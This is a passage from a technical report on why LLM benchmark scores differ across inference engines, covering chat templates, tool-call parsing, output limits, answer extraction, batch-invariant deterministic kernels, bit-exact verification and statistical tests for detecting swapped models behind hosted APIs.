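Other engines have had the same bug. In March 2025, nike00811 (2025), in *[Bugfix] llm.chat bos token duplicate*, proposed a fix for one of vLLM's chat functions. llama.cpp's step for removing duplicate start tokens relied on a setting that could disagree with the model's template, and when it did, both tokens stayed in. The fix, *common : fix double bos, use common_chat_templates for add_bos and add_eos*, takes the setting from the template instead.

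### One tool request on four engines

Requests that include tools run more of the engine's code than plain prompts do. The harness sends a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the parameters it accepts. The model processes only tokens, so the engine uses the model's chat template to write this list into the prompt. After the model replies, a parser looks for a tool call in the text and returns it in a structured form that the harness can execute.

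In September 2026, Tang and Zheng reported how four engines handle the same tool request. Ollama and llama.cpp ran identical weight files, while vLLM and SGLang ran the original published weights:

| Model | Ollama | llama.cpp | vLLM, default | SGLang, default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 0.5B | Text | Text | Refused | Text |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Structured call | Structured call | Not tested | Not tested |
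| Phi-3 mini | Refused | Text | Refused | Text |
| Gemma 3 270M | Refused | Text | Not tested | Not tested |

Ollama and vLLM rejected the tool-call requests for different reasons. Ollama rejects them if the model's template doesn't support tools. vLLM rejects them unless the person who started the server enabled tool calls and chose a parser. When Tang and Zheng did both for two models, vLLM accepted the requests but still returned no structured calls. Qwen had put its call in a code block that the parser didn't recognise, and Phi-3 had answered in prose.

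Ollama's refusals could turn into the 0% scores mentioned earlier because, after several failed retries, the harness recorded a generic error message as the model's response. It did not save the type of error.

Tang and Zheng got very different results when they described the tools in the prompt's text and left the tool list out of the request. On average over eight runs, 38% of Phi-3's turns then contained a valid call. Gemma 3 4B made a valid call in every turn in which it responded, but it gave no response in about half of its turns. These percentages are rough because there were so few runs, and the 95% interval for Phi-3 is 12% to 75%. The refusals are much more reliable evidence, since they occurred on every run and again on two other tasks. They apply to Ollama 0.30.8, and a later release could accept other models.

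Using the same text description for every model would make the requests uniform, but it could affect how well a model performs. Llama 3.2 produced valid calls 82% of the time when it received both the structured list and the description, but only 44% with the description alone. Tang and Zheng recommend using a fixed interface to compare models. For evaluations of a complete system, they recommend reporting the server's configuration as part of what was tested.

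Their data also contain a case where only the final averaging changed the score. With tools described in the text, Qwen2.5-Coder 0.5B made valid calls in 85% of all turns across eight runs, but averaging the eight runs' separate rates gave 34%. Most runs failed within two turns, while one looped and made valid calls for 41 turns. A specification should therefore include how to combine scores across runs.

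### Changing only the output limit

An output limit is a single whole number, so a validator can compare it trivially. Verma measured how much it can matter by running Qwen3-8B on GSM8K with the same prompts, greedy decoding and scoring rule each time:

| Output limit in tokens | Accuracy | Replies cut off |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08% | 100% |
| 64 | 2.27% | 100% |
| 128 | 4.85% | 99.1% |
| 256 | 51.55% | 59.2% |
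| 512 | 92.04% | 3.0% |
| 1,024 | 93.18% | 0.2% |

With a limit of eight tokens, the model answered one of 1,319 questions correctly. The share of replies cut off is a useful warning but doesn't measure the share of wrong answers. At 256 tokens, only 40.8% of the replies finished, yet 51.55% of the answers counted as correct, so the extraction rule must have found the right number in many unfinished replies.

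The same token limit can also leave a model different amounts of room to answer. When Verma turned on Qwen3-8B's thinking mode with a 256-token limit, the model's accuracy was 8.4%. It had used the entire limit on reasoning before beginning its answer.

If a specification doesn't set a token limit, an engine that stops at 128 tokens and one that stops at 1,024 both satisfy it. The sum of 256, 1 and 1 posed the same problem, but fixing it here takes almost no work, because the evaluator only has to write a number into the specification.

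Raising the token limit makes no difference if every reply ends before the lower limit. Seven of Verma's 1,319 final answers changed when the limit was raised from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens. In his other run with the 1,024-token limit, only about three replies reached it, so some of the seven changes were probably due to rounding.

### Scoring the same replies in different ways

For his comparison of extraction rules, Verma generated one set of replies, with a limit of 512 tokens, and never changed it. This is the scoring step of the validator, applied to rules that were supposed to find the same answers:

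| Rule | Correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Last number in the reply | 1,192 | 90.37% |
| Number after a marker of four hash signs | 1,159 | 87.87% |
| Number after "answer is", "final answer" or a closing equals sign, otherwise the last number | 720 | 54.59% |

The loosest rule did worst because it sometimes picked up an intermediate result. In a reply about Janet's ducks, it might stop at "16 − 3 − 4 = 9" and extract 9. Taking the last number can also fail, since a correct reply could end "She makes $18 a day by selling 9 eggs." A validator would list the replies on which the rules disagree, but a person would still have to decide which rule is right.

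In Verma's output-limit experiment, the same model scored 92.04% on the same benchmark, with the same engine version and 512-token limit. That is higher than all three scores here, and the conditions he lists don't explain the gap. The prompt or the extraction rule probably differed, and saved token IDs and scoring code would show whether either did.

Scores on multiple-choice tests can change even more. The harness can let the model write an answer and extract the letter, or it can read the probabilities the model gives to the possible answers. Verma tried both methods on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a four-option test of general knowledge, in a run he recorded as Qwen3-14B. Three set-ups scored between 75.2% and 77.2%. The fourth scored 21.1%, below the 25% expected from guessing. In that set-up, the harness applied a chat template and read the probabilities of the answer letters at the first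 position of the reply, where the model would not necessarily put a letter. A similar mismatch lowered the score by 12.6 points for Llama 3.1 8B but only 1.6 for Mistral 7B.

Moving to another engine can force this change of method. EleutherAI notes that tests based on answer probabilities don't work on endpoints that accept only chat messages. An evaluator using such an endpoint must have the model write its answer instead, which is a different test.

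The order of solved examples in the prompt can also affect accuracy. Verma put the same five examples in five different orders, and Qwen3-8B's accuracy on 1,000 MMLU questions ranged from 35.8% to 69.8%. lm-evaluation-harness picks such examples at random by default. Comparing token IDs would detect a changed order at the first differing token.

### Existing tools and ported benchmarks

Several tools do part of this work. EleutherAI's script compares vLLM with transformers, and its harness can write out the prompts for a sample of items and save every reply. Together they provide most of the data needed for the check, but not the token IDs inside the engine.

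NVIDIA's *Comparing Evaluation Runs* describes a command in its evaluation software that compares two finished runs. The command reports both replies side by side for each question whose result changed, applies a statistical test, and returns a verdict of pass, warn, block or inconclusive. For a valid comparison, NVIDIA tells users to match the benchmark, the selection of questions, the prompt template, the number of repeats and the maximum number of problems. An exact validator would check such conditions itself, down to the token IDs, before anyone compared the scores.

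People also do the check by hand. In February 2024, a user reported in *cannot reproduce gsm8k score with vllm* that a model scored 72.48% on vLLM but 68.54% on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which used transformers. The leaderboard's staff suggested running 20 questions on transformers and comparing the probabilities and the generated text. This can reveal a difference, but comparing the prompts first would show whether the difference arose before the model ran or inside it.

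Similar problems arise when someone rewrites a benchmark for another harness. Hugging Face found that LLaMA models scored very differently on MMLU in EleutherAI's harness than in the paper that introduced the models. Its post *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes how the company's staff looked for the cause by running three implementations of MMLU on the same models and comparing the results.

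When EleutherAI's contributors add a benchmark, they use the procedure that model developers agree on, if there is one. Otherwise they use a clear official implementation or, failing that, whatever procedure evaluators agree on. If none of these exists, they choose among the common versions. EleutherAI discourages comparing scores across papers, but it expects people to do so anyway and wants to limit the harm. Following these rules makes a port more likely to resemble other versions but doesn't prove that it does.

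A port is easier to check exactly than an engine because the check doesn't have to run the model. A developer can have both versions build every prompt, tokenize the prompts with the same tokenizer, and compare the token IDs and settings. Both scorers can then process the same saved replies. This would help projects such as Lighteval, Hugging Face's harness, which can now run benchmarks through Inspect. Lighteval's developers are still converting some of the tasks, according to Hugging Face's *Evaluate your model with Inspect-AI*.

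### What hosted services hide

All of this assumes the evaluator can see what reaches the model. Of the 200 engines that Pape and colleagues counted, 51 are managed services and 28 are routers, which pass requests on to other services. A managed service typically accepts chat messages and applies the template on its own servers, so the evaluator knows what the harness sent but not which tokens the model received. Many services report the number of prompt tokens. The evaluator could use that count to detect a prompt with 29 tokens instead of 28, but not a prompt in which one token had replaced another.

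Some services also don't accept all the settings in a specification. Anthropic's interface has rejected the temperature and two related sampling settings since its version of 21 October 2026, so Inspect leaves them out and logs a warning. Inspect also doesn't send a temperature to Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, because that model uses fixed sampling. Meta's interface doesn't support stop strings, and it lets the model decide whether to call a tool even if the specification requires a call. A specification that requires greedy decoding or a particular stop string therefore can't be translated faithfully for some of these services, and a validator should report a failure.

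Even the model can change while its name stays the same. DeepSeek retired the name deepseek-v4-flash on 10 September 2026 and has since answered requests for it with V4.1 Flash. An evaluator who ran the same file in August and October would have tested two different models.

If Meta restricts a user's access after repeated policy violations, streamed requests return a refusal to every prompt. A safety test could then wrongly record that the model refuses everything, much as Tang and Zheng's harness could wrongly record that models never call a tool.

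For managed services, Pape and colleagues recommend reporting the provider, the exact model name, the date, all settings and any version identifier the service returns. For routers, they also recommend reporting which service answered each request and whether the router retried or switched to another model. They recommend describing the result as time-dependent if the evaluator can fix neither the route nor the model version.

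## Engines built to give bit-identical output

Two runs with the same token IDs and settings can still differ in their arithmetic. Since September 2025, developers have built several engine modes that remove part of this difference by fixing the order in which the engine adds numbers. Most aim for batch invariance, meaning that a request's output bits do not depend on which other requests the engine processes with it. Many started from Thinking Machines' kernels, which reduced 80 versions of one reply to one.

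### How batch-invariant kernels add

The long sums in a forward pass occur in normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention. A batch-invariant normalisation kernel assigns each token to a single core, which adds up that token's squares in a fixed order, so a larger batch doesn't change any token's sum. However, most cores are idle when there are few tokens.

In a matrix multiplication, the kernel uses the same block size for all batches and never splits a sum among cores. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of Thinking Machines' kernels reached 194 trillion operations per second on a multiplication from Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 527 trillion for NVIDIA's standard library. Invariance explains only part of this gap, because the kernel also lacked some newer GPU features that NVIDIA's library uses.

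Attention kernels often have to split their long sums, and ordinary engines choose the number of parts according to the load. Always using two parts would remove that influence, but the boundary between the parts could still move. Suppose the sixth token of a text has an attention sum of 256 and five ones. When the engine generates the text, it processes this token alone, and each part has three products. If the text later returns as part of an eight-token prompt, the engine processes all eight tokens together and puts the boundary after the fourth. With bfloat16 totals, the results are:

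| Rule | Sixth token alone | Sixth token in a prompt of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Always two parts | (256, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1) give 260 | (256, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1) give 258 |
| Always parts of four | (256, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1) give 258 | (256, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1) give 258 |

Thinking Machines therefore fixed the size of the parts and let their number grow with the text. Not splitting at all also works, because no boundary can move, but it is slow for long texts.

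The engine must also keep to these boundaries when it processes a long prompt in chunks. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (September 2025) gives an example with two prompts of 6,000 tokens, chunks of up to 8,192 tokens and attention parts of 2,048. SGLang would normally fill the first chunk with the whole first prompt and 2,192 tokens of the second. This would cut the second prompt's second part after 144 tokens, at a position that depends on the length of the first prompt. In its deterministic mode, SGLang instead ends the chunk after the last complete part.

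### The modes in vLLM and SGLang

vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes a beta feature that users switch on when they start the engine. It runs on NVIDIA GPUs from the A100's generation onwards, three types of AMD Instinct GPU, and Intel GPUs that support the Triton kernel language. The developers have validated it on models from about 20 families, including DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3, Llama 3 and gpt-oss-120b. Other models may work too.

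For models split across several GPUs, vLLM adds the GPUs' partial sums in a fixed order, with one known exception. If the size of the data to be combined isn't a multiple of 16 bytes, vLLM can switch between two methods of adding depending on the batch size. None of the validated models has this problem. The feature also turns off several faster ways of combining partial sums and, on some GPUs, PyTorch's compiler.

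LMSYS, the organisation behind SGLang, tested the engine's deterministic mode on Qwen3-8B with three attention libraries. The tests varied the batch size, mixed short and long prompts, and used prompts with the same opening text. Across 50 trials, the normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs for the same prompt, while the deterministic mode always produced one. The deterministic mode took 34% longer than the normal mode on average with two of the libraries and 45% to 55% longer with the third.

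The SGLang mode also makes random sampling repeatable. For each token i, the engine computes

z(i)/T + g(i),

where g(i) is a noise value that a hash function derives from the request's seed, and it picks the token with the highest total. With the right distribution of noise (the Gumbel distribution), each token wins exactly as often as its probability p(i) requires. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *DETENT*, found a gap in this. Seeded replies stayed the same when every request in the batch used plain temperature sampling, but changed in all 20 tests in which one neighbouring request used greedy decoding or another sampling method.

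### Keeping the result when the number of GPUs changes

A batch-invariant engine can still give different results on two GPUs and on four, because the model's matrices are divided differently. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (November 2025), by Zhang, Ding and colleagues, solves this with a fixed tree of pairwise additions. For 256 and seven ones, the tree is

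((256 + 1) + (1 + 1)) + ((1 + 1) + (1 + 1)),

which gives 262 in bfloat16. One GPU can do all seven additions. With two GPUs, each handles one half of the tree, and the last addition combines their results. With four, each handles a quarter. The same pairs meet in every case, so the result is always 262. Zhang and colleagues prove this for any number of GPUs that is a power of two, provided that the terms divide evenly among them.

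They tested the method in 12 set-ups, combining one, two, four or eight GPUs with three batch sizes. On problems from AIME'24, Qwen3-8B gave this many different texts per problem on average:

| Kernels | Different texts in 12 set-ups |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12.00 |
| Batch-invariant | 7.87 |
| Batch-invariant with fixed tree | 1 |

The middle figure is close to the expected eight. On one or two GPUs, the batch size no longer affected the output, so each of those GPU counts contributed one text. Two partial sums have the same total in either order. On four or eight GPUs, the step that combined the partial sums could still add them in different orders, so each of those counts contributed up to three texts, for a total of up to eight.

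The full method took 22% to 63% longer than ordinary inference on four GPUs. vLLM also divided long prompts into chunks when memory was short, and users could not turn this off. Chunking could affect the results, so the researchers had to process one request at a time when they ran their largest model on two GPUs of one type.

### DeepSeek's kernels for training and inference

In reinforcement learning, an inference engine generates replies, and separate training software then calculates how probable each token was. The usual methods assume that both programs compute the same probabilities, so developers of training systems have their own reason to want bit-identical output. DeepSeek built its V4 models, the larger of which has 1.6 trillion parameters, around kernels designed to produce it.

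One of the main drawbacks of not splitting attention sums is that it can leave GPU cores idle. If a GPU has 132 cores and each handles one request at a time, a batch of 140 requests leaves 124 cores idle while the last eight requests run. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a second attention kernel for these remaining requests, which spreads each request over several cores but adds the numbers in the same order as the first kernel. The engine can then use whichever kernel is faster without changing the result.

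For matrix multiplication, DeepSeek uses its own library, DeepGEMM, and mostly avoids splitting sums. It calls the overhead of batch-invariant text generation "negligible" and says its matrix kernels match or beat split ones in most major cases, but it gives no measurements for either claim. Xin and colleagues' tests support the second claim: DeepGEMM took between 1% less and 2% more time than NVIDIA's library on average, depending on the model. The large slowdown that Gond and colleagues measured was therefore mostly due to the particular kernel they tested.

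### Checking the tokens afterwards

Three systems from 2026 avoid rewriting most kernels. Two of them rely on position invariance, a weaker property that most standard kernels already have. A position-invariant kernel computes the same result for a token at any position in the batch, as long as the batch size stays the same.

LLM-42, which Gond and colleagues built on SGLang, generates tokens with the ordinary fast kernels. After a set number of tokens, such as 64, it checks them by running them through the model again in a batch of fixed size. It keeps all tokens up to the first mismatch, replaces the mismatched token with the one from the check, and discards the rest. In the question about Janet's ducks, suppose the fast run writes "16 − 3 − 4 = 8" and continues, but the check gives "9" after the equals sign. LLM-42 keeps the text up to the equals sign, adds the 9, and generates the rest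 again.

The check also replaces the stored intermediate results for the tokens it covers. Otherwise, small differences from the fast run could change later tokens even if all the earlier ones matched. Each check confirms at least one new token, so the process can't get stuck.

LLM-42 lets users choose which requests get repeatable output. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests, one of which needed it. SGLang generated 931 tokens per second in its normal mode but only about 415 in its deterministic mode, which slows down the whole batch. LLM-42 generated 911 tokens per second. An evaluator who shares a server with other users would benefit from this choice, but in a dedicated evaluation run, every request needs repeatable output.

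### Keeping the batch size constant

*CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to give bit-identical output. CoRun processes each prompt alone, so other prompts can't affect it. When generating replies, it keeps the batch size fixed, at 256 in the paper's tests, and fills unused places with dummy tokens. It doesn't split attention sums during generation, and each request keeps its own random-number state when it moves to another place in the batch.

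The researchers prove by induction that a reply doesn't depend on the other requests, its place in the batch or the order of arrival. Two runs of the same prompt start with identical states because each was processed alone. If their states are identical before a token is chosen, the fixed batch size and position-invariant kernels produce identical logits, and the matching random-number states select the same token, so the states are also identical afterwards. The proof assumes that the kernels are position-invariant and that the hardware, software and number of GPUs stay the same. The accompanying test used only 32 prompts per model and replies of at most eight tokens.

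CoRun had 15% to 324% higher throughput than vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but its dummy tokens add a lot of overhead when there are few real requests. With a single active request, CoRun was slower than vLLM's mode once the fixed batch size exceeded 64. This can happen at the end of an evaluation, when one long reasoning reply is still running after the others have finished.

### Fixing the choice of kernel

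Xin and colleagues based their system, Detent, on the observation that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant once their parameters are fixed. The batch affects the result because the engine chooses the kernel and parameters according to batch size. For example, engines keep a table of settings for mixture-of-experts layers and use the row closest to the current number of tokens, whereas Detent always uses the same row.

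Detent represents the code that selects a kernel as a graph of values, each depending on earlier ones. It then finds the smallest set of values that, if held constant, stops the batch from affecting the choice of kernel. For the attention kernel in Llama-3.1-70B, the graph has 8,076 values, and holding three constant is enough. Detent then searches for the constants that run fastest on the expected traffic, which took 10 to 19 minutes per workload.

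Detent guarantees that the selection doesn't depend on the batch, but the user must supply batch-invariant kernels. Detent gave the same bits in all 26 tests, which changed the batch, a request's place in it or the use of cached results, or repeated a run. SGLang's normal mode failed five or nine of the tests, depending on the model. Detent took 4% to 17% longer per token than the engines' normal modes.

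Xin and colleagues also ran GSM8K in SGLang at three levels of load. In the normal mode, load alone changed the text for 790 of the 1,319 questions with Qwen3-30B-A3B and the final answer for 33. With Llama-3.1-70B, it changed 484 texts and 16 answers. In the deterministic mode, the text never changed. Detent produced the same text at the two higher loads but could produce different text at the lowest, because the researchers had tuned its constants separately for each load and the low-load version split attention sums. An evaluator who uses Detent therefore has to record the constants and reuse them in later runs.

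### Why the cost figures disagree

Published figures for SGLang's deterministic mode range from a small slowdown to more than sixfold. The table converts them to running time or latency relative to the normal mode:

| Measured by | Test | Relative time |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B on four GPUs, batches of 64 | 1.1–1.3 |
| LMSYS | Qwen3-8B on one GPU, 256 requests | 1.2–1.6 |
| Gond and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, 4,096 requests, throughput | 1.3–1.6 |
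| Gond and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, 12 to 18 new requests per second, median latency | 2.2–3.7 |
| Xin and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, 12 to 18 new requests per second, median latency | 1.4–1.5 |
| Xin and colleagues | Two larger models on four GPUs, latency per token | 1.6–6.3 |

Some of the high delay figures are due to queueing. If requests arrive faster than the slower mode can process them, each waits longer than the one before, so the measured delay depends on how long the test runs. An evaluation with a fixed set of questions doesn't have this problem, so the throughput figures are a better guide to its total running time.

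Throughput comparisons also depend on software versions. Xin and colleagues found that SGLang's deterministic mode ran 1.76 times as fast in their version as in the older one that LLM-42 was built on. That speedup explains nearly all of the difference between two measurements of LLM-42 when every request needed repeatable output. Gond and colleagues measured 6% lower throughput than SGLang's deterministic mode on a set of real chats, while Xin and colleagues' figures for the same kind of test imply 46% lower throughput. Dividing 0.94 by 1.76 gives 0.53, or 47% lower throughput.

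Zhao and colleagues also found LLM-42 slower than a batch-invariant mode when all requests needed guaranteed bit-identical output. In their tests, LLM-42 rejected 18% to 45% of its tokens, whereas Gond and colleagues originally reported recomputing only 0.3% on the same collection of chats with the same 64-token window. These figures are harder to reconcile because the models, the number of simultaneous requests and the exact definitions differ. The highest rate came from a mixture-of-experts model, where a rounding difference might send a token to different subnetworks.

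Xin and colleagues found that vLLM's bit-identical mode had 2.8 to 10.3 times the normal latency per token. The version they tested used a slow general-purpose method to combine partial sums from several GPUs. The current documentation describes a faster method, so the slowdown may now be smaller.

### Identical bits on the same type of GPU

None of these modes is strictly necessary for repeating a run. In June 2026, Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, showed that ordinary vLLM and transformers usually give identical bits if someone reproduces the original conditions. Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and his aim is to let an inspector check what a distrusted operator has computed, for instance under an international AI agreement. The operator would have to record:

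- the GPU model
- the exact weights, including their number format
- how the model was divided among GPUs
- the versions of all software and any custom kernels
- the batch size at every forward pass.

If the engine mixes prompts and replies in one pass, the record also needs the length and stage of each request. The content of the other requests doesn't matter. In Cankaya's tests, different cards of the same GPU model gave identical results, even across cloud providers. A small update to NVIDIA's CUDA software changed nothing on an A100, but moving from CUDA 11.8 to 12.1 changed the model's intermediate results by 1% to 5%.

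The exceptions were a few models with weights stored as small integers. One kernel for converting such weights used atomic adds, so output differed even between repeated runs under the same conditions. Qwen3-8B's output became repeatable when vLLM used a different conversion kernel.

An inspector doesn't need to repeat everything. If a share p of the records is false and the inspector checks k random ones, the chance of finding at least one is

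1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p at 0.1% and k at 3,200, this is about 96%. The same calculation would apply to an audit of a large set of published evaluation replies.

### Other types of GPU

Different GPU models normally give different bits, partly because their tensor cores add numbers differently. Cankaya addressed this by writing a program that imitates the GPU's arithmetic on an ordinary processor. It reproduces how the tensor cores drop digits, the order of additions in each kernel, and the approximations for functions such as the exponential, which he measured for every possible 32-bit input.

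For Qwen3-4B, the program's results matched every number captured from the feed-forward part of a layer on four GPU models. In the attention part, they matched all 71 million numbers captured for a 4,000-token text. Such a program specifies exactly one result for each input, unlike the exchange formats. But it specifies the results for one combination of GPU and kernels, and a new kernel version could require changes. The program covers only NVIDIA GPUs and does not yet include mixture-of-experts models.

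The alternative is to make every device follow the same rules. *Verde* (2025) presents RepOps, a library by the company Gensyn that fixes the order of additions and has its own versions of functions such as the exponential and sine. According to *OPEN-1B* (2026), RepOps gives identical bits on CPUs, NVIDIA GPUs and Apple GPUs. This also requires the library to control when a device merges a multiplication and an addition into one step, and to handle random numbers in its own way.

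*OPEN-1B* adopts, as a principle, the behaviour of the least capable device, even on hardware that could do better. This loses some speed. The approach is close to the strict source program described earlier, in which every sum has one permitted order, and it shows that such a program can run on very different hardware.

### Other engines

Separate programs can give bit-identical output if they do their arithmetic in the same way. Zhang and colleagues put the same kernels into vLLM, which split the model across four GPUs, and into a PyTorch training program, which did not split it this way. They also had to use the same attention code in both, turn off chunking, and match smaller operations such as normalisation. The two programs then gave every token exactly the same probability.

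None of the systems above guarantees identical bits across vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp as their developers ship them. Even Detent, which uses the same kernels in vLLM and SGLang, guarantees equal output only within one engine and version, and Xin and colleagues don't report comparing the two engines' bits. An evaluator who turns on the deterministic modes in both vLLM and SGLang gets a repeatable score from each, but the two scores may differ.

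### An engine can repeat the same mistake

In the attention example, the exact sum of 256 and five ones is 261. Splitting the sum into parts of four always gave 258, while the unstable rule gave 260 in one of the two cases, so the repeatable rule was no more accurate. Likewise, the check in LLM-42 determines the final token but isn't inherently closer to exact arithmetic than the fast run. It could also replace a correct 9 with an 8, and it would make the same error on every run.

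Xin and colleagues found similar GSM8K accuracy in SGLang's deterministic and normal modes. Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 93.6% in deterministic mode and 93.7% to 94.0% in normal mode. Llama-3.1-70B scored 94.7% in deterministic mode and 94.6% to 94.9% in normal mode. These differences are well within the statistical uncertainty. With seeded sampling, repeating a run with the same seed gives the same replies, so measuring how much the score varies requires several seeds.

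Errors outside the arithmetic also become repeatable. With a duplicated start token, a batch-invariant engine would give the same lowered score on every run. If two engines shared a kernel that skipped a row of a matrix, they could agree on every bit and both be wrong. Finding that error requires an independent check, such as trying to prove that the kernel computes the intended formula or comparing it with another implementation. Repeatability still makes the search easier, because if a bit changes after an engineer edits one line of code, the other requests on the server can't be the cause.

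## Statistical tests of whether two engines give the same results

The bit-identical modes work within one engine, so an evaluator who moves a test from vLLM to llama.cpp still has to compare two programs with different arithmetic. Many tests also use random sampling, so two engines can produce different replies even if their probabilities are equal. The evaluator then needs statistical tests to compare either the distributions of replies or the scores.

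### Equal seeds, different tokens

To sample a token, an engine can draw a random number between 0 and 1 and give each token a share of that range equal to its probability. Two engines can both do this correctly and still pick different tokens from the same draw. Suppose the model gives "know" 70% and "have" 30%, and two engines with the same seed both draw 0.8. Engine A sorts the tokens by probability, so "know" covers the range up to 0.7 and the engine picks "have". Engine B sorts them by token ID, which puts "have" first, so "have" covers the range up to 0.3 and the engine picks "know".

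Engines can also differ in how they produce and use random numbers. SGLang's deterministic mode picks a token by adding random noise to every logit instead of dividing a range among the tokens. If an engine draws the numbers for a whole batch from one stream, each request's numbers depend on its place in the batch. Different random number generators can also turn the same seed into different numbers. So a seed that helps one engine repeat its replies doesn't make another engine produce the same ones.

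Suppose two engines each choose between two tokens with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. If their draws are independent, they pick the same token with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. After ten such choices, only 0.4% of replies still match, so different texts in a sampled test don't indicate a fault. The engines should give every possible reply the same or nearly the same probability.

### From logit errors to expected scores

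If no logit differs by more than ε between two engines, greedy decoding picks the same token on both whenever the highest logit on either engine exceeds the second-highest by more than 2ε. No margin guarantees the same token under sampling, because any change in the logits can slightly change the probabilities.

The total variation distance measures the size of that change. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of outcomes. If one engine gives "know" 70% and the other gives it 68%, and both give the rest to "have", the distance is 0.02.

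At temperature one, the bound on this distance follows from the odds. Let S be any set of tokens and s its probability on the first engine. Its odds are

s / (1 − s) = (sum of exp(z(i)) over tokens in S) / (sum of exp(z(i)) over all other tokens).

On the second engine, the top sum can be larger by a factor of at most exp(ε), and the bottom sum can be smaller by the same factor. The odds can therefore grow by a factor of at most exp(2ε). This raises the probability of S most when it starts just below one half and ends just above it, going from 1/(1 + exp(ε)) to exp(ε)/(1 + exp(ε)). The difference is

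(exp(ε) − 1) / (exp(ε) + 1) = tanh(ε/2).

With ε = 0.01, this is about 0.005, for example when a token's probability rises from 49.75% to 50.25%. At another temperature T, ε/T replaces ε.

For a whole reply, imagine pairing the engines' random draws so that they agree as often as possible. As long as the texts have matched so far, the next tokens agree with a probability of at least 1 − tanh(ε/2). The total variation distance between the distributions of n-token replies is therefore at most

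1 − (1 − tanh(ε/2))ⁿ.

For 1,000 tokens and ε = 0.01, the bound on the distance between the two engines' reply distributions is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.993. If each reply scores between 0 and 1, the expected scores can't differ by more than this bound. A bound this large certifies almost nothing, because a model with an expected score of 90% on one engine could have any expected score from 0% to 100% on the other.

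A different argument gives a tighter bound, because small shifts in many tokens partly get lost in the randomness of sampling. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are, adds up over the tokens of a reply, and each token contributes at most ε²/2. Pinsker's inequality converts the total into a bound on total variation:

√(nε²/4) = (ε/2)√n.

In the same example, the tighter bound is 0.158, so the expected scores differ by at most about 16 points. That is still about as large as the biggest gap Pape and colleagues measured between engines. An ε of 0.01 is also optimistic, because rounding the final logits to bfloat16 can by itself cause an ε of 0.0625. At that value, even the tighter bound is 0.99.

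Both bounds cover the worst case, in which rounding errors always make wrong answers more likely on one engine. Actual rounding errors don't consistently do this, so the real difference is probably far smaller, but an evaluator has to measure it.

### Comparing two samples of replies

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test for whether a hosted service still runs the model its name promises. An auditor collects several replies to each prompt from the service and from a reference copy of the model. The auditor then counts how many positions hold the same token in each pair of replies to the same prompt, and calculates

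D = average matches within A + average matches within B − 2 × average matches between A and B.

Suppose each reply is one token, and A outputs "know" 70% of the time and "have" 30%, while B outputs each half the time. Two replies from A match with probability 0.58, two from B with probability 0.5, and one from each with probability 0.5. D is 0.58 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.08. If both engines had A's probabilities, D would be zero on average.

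With few samples, D varies by chance. To find out by how much, the auditor repeatedly draws both samples from the reference model and calculates D each time. If the observed D is larger than 95% of these values, the auditor rejects the hypothesis that the distributions are equal.

In simulations with 25 prompts, 50-token replies and an average of ten replies per prompt, the test had a median power (the probability of detecting a difference that exists) of 77.4%. The differences were coarser number formats and watermarks, which alter a model's word choices so that a detector can later recognise its text. The test was much weaker at telling float16 from float32, which is closer to the kind of difference between two correct engines.

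Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints, each a particular model at a particular provider, from nine companies. They accepted both float16 and float32, so an endpoint failed only if its replies differed from those produced in either format. Eleven failed. In a benchmark of programming tasks, the distance between two services explained only about 39% of the variation in how far their accuracies differed. For example, two services could both fail nearly every task but write very different wrong answers.

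A distance of zero also doesn't prove that the distributions are equal, because the test compares one position at a time. Suppose A writes "yes yes" or "no no" with equal probability, and B writes "yes no" or "no yes" with equal probability. On both engines, "yes" and "no" are equally likely at each position, so D is zero on average, although A and B never write the same reply.

Other researchers got weaker results. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that the test's power against 8-bit versions of smaller models was always below 20% and usually close to 5%, which is what guessing would achieve. It also reports large distances between copies of the same model, even at a reputable provider, and attributes them to different inference software. An auditor looking for swapped models would count these differences as false alarms, but someone comparing engines wants to find them.

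A later test by Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, needs only one reply per prompt from the service. The auditor generates many replies with the reference model, say 100, and scores every reply, including the service's, by how likely its tokens are under the reference model. If the service's reply scores higher than 37 of the 100, its rank is 37%. If the service runs the reference model, the ranks from many prompts should spread evenly between 0% and 100%. Zhu and colleagues detected 4-bit versions and other substitutes more often with this test than with Gao and colleagues' test, using the same number of requests to the service.

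### Which differences should count

Honest providers also use different settings, so Mei, Tian and colleagues (*API-TAIL*, 2026) calibrated both earlier tests to accept 16 to 18 legitimate configurations of each model. Neither test could then detect a provider that answered 10% of 200 requests with a cheaper model.

Their own method first finds the temperature at which the whole set of replies looks most typical of the model. It then counts the replies that are still more than three standard deviations more surprising than expected under the model. On 26 ordinary endpoints, at most 6.9% of audits raised a false alarm. With 200 requests, the method detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It almost never detected one older version of the same model in long replies.

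This method suits an audit for swapped models but not a comparison of engines, because it is designed to ignore changes in temperature. It also counts a repetition penalty of 1.1 as a legitimate configuration. This penalty is the Ollama default, and removing it raised the DeepSeek model's GSM8K score by more than 11 points, so an endpoint could pass the audit and still give a very different benchmark score.

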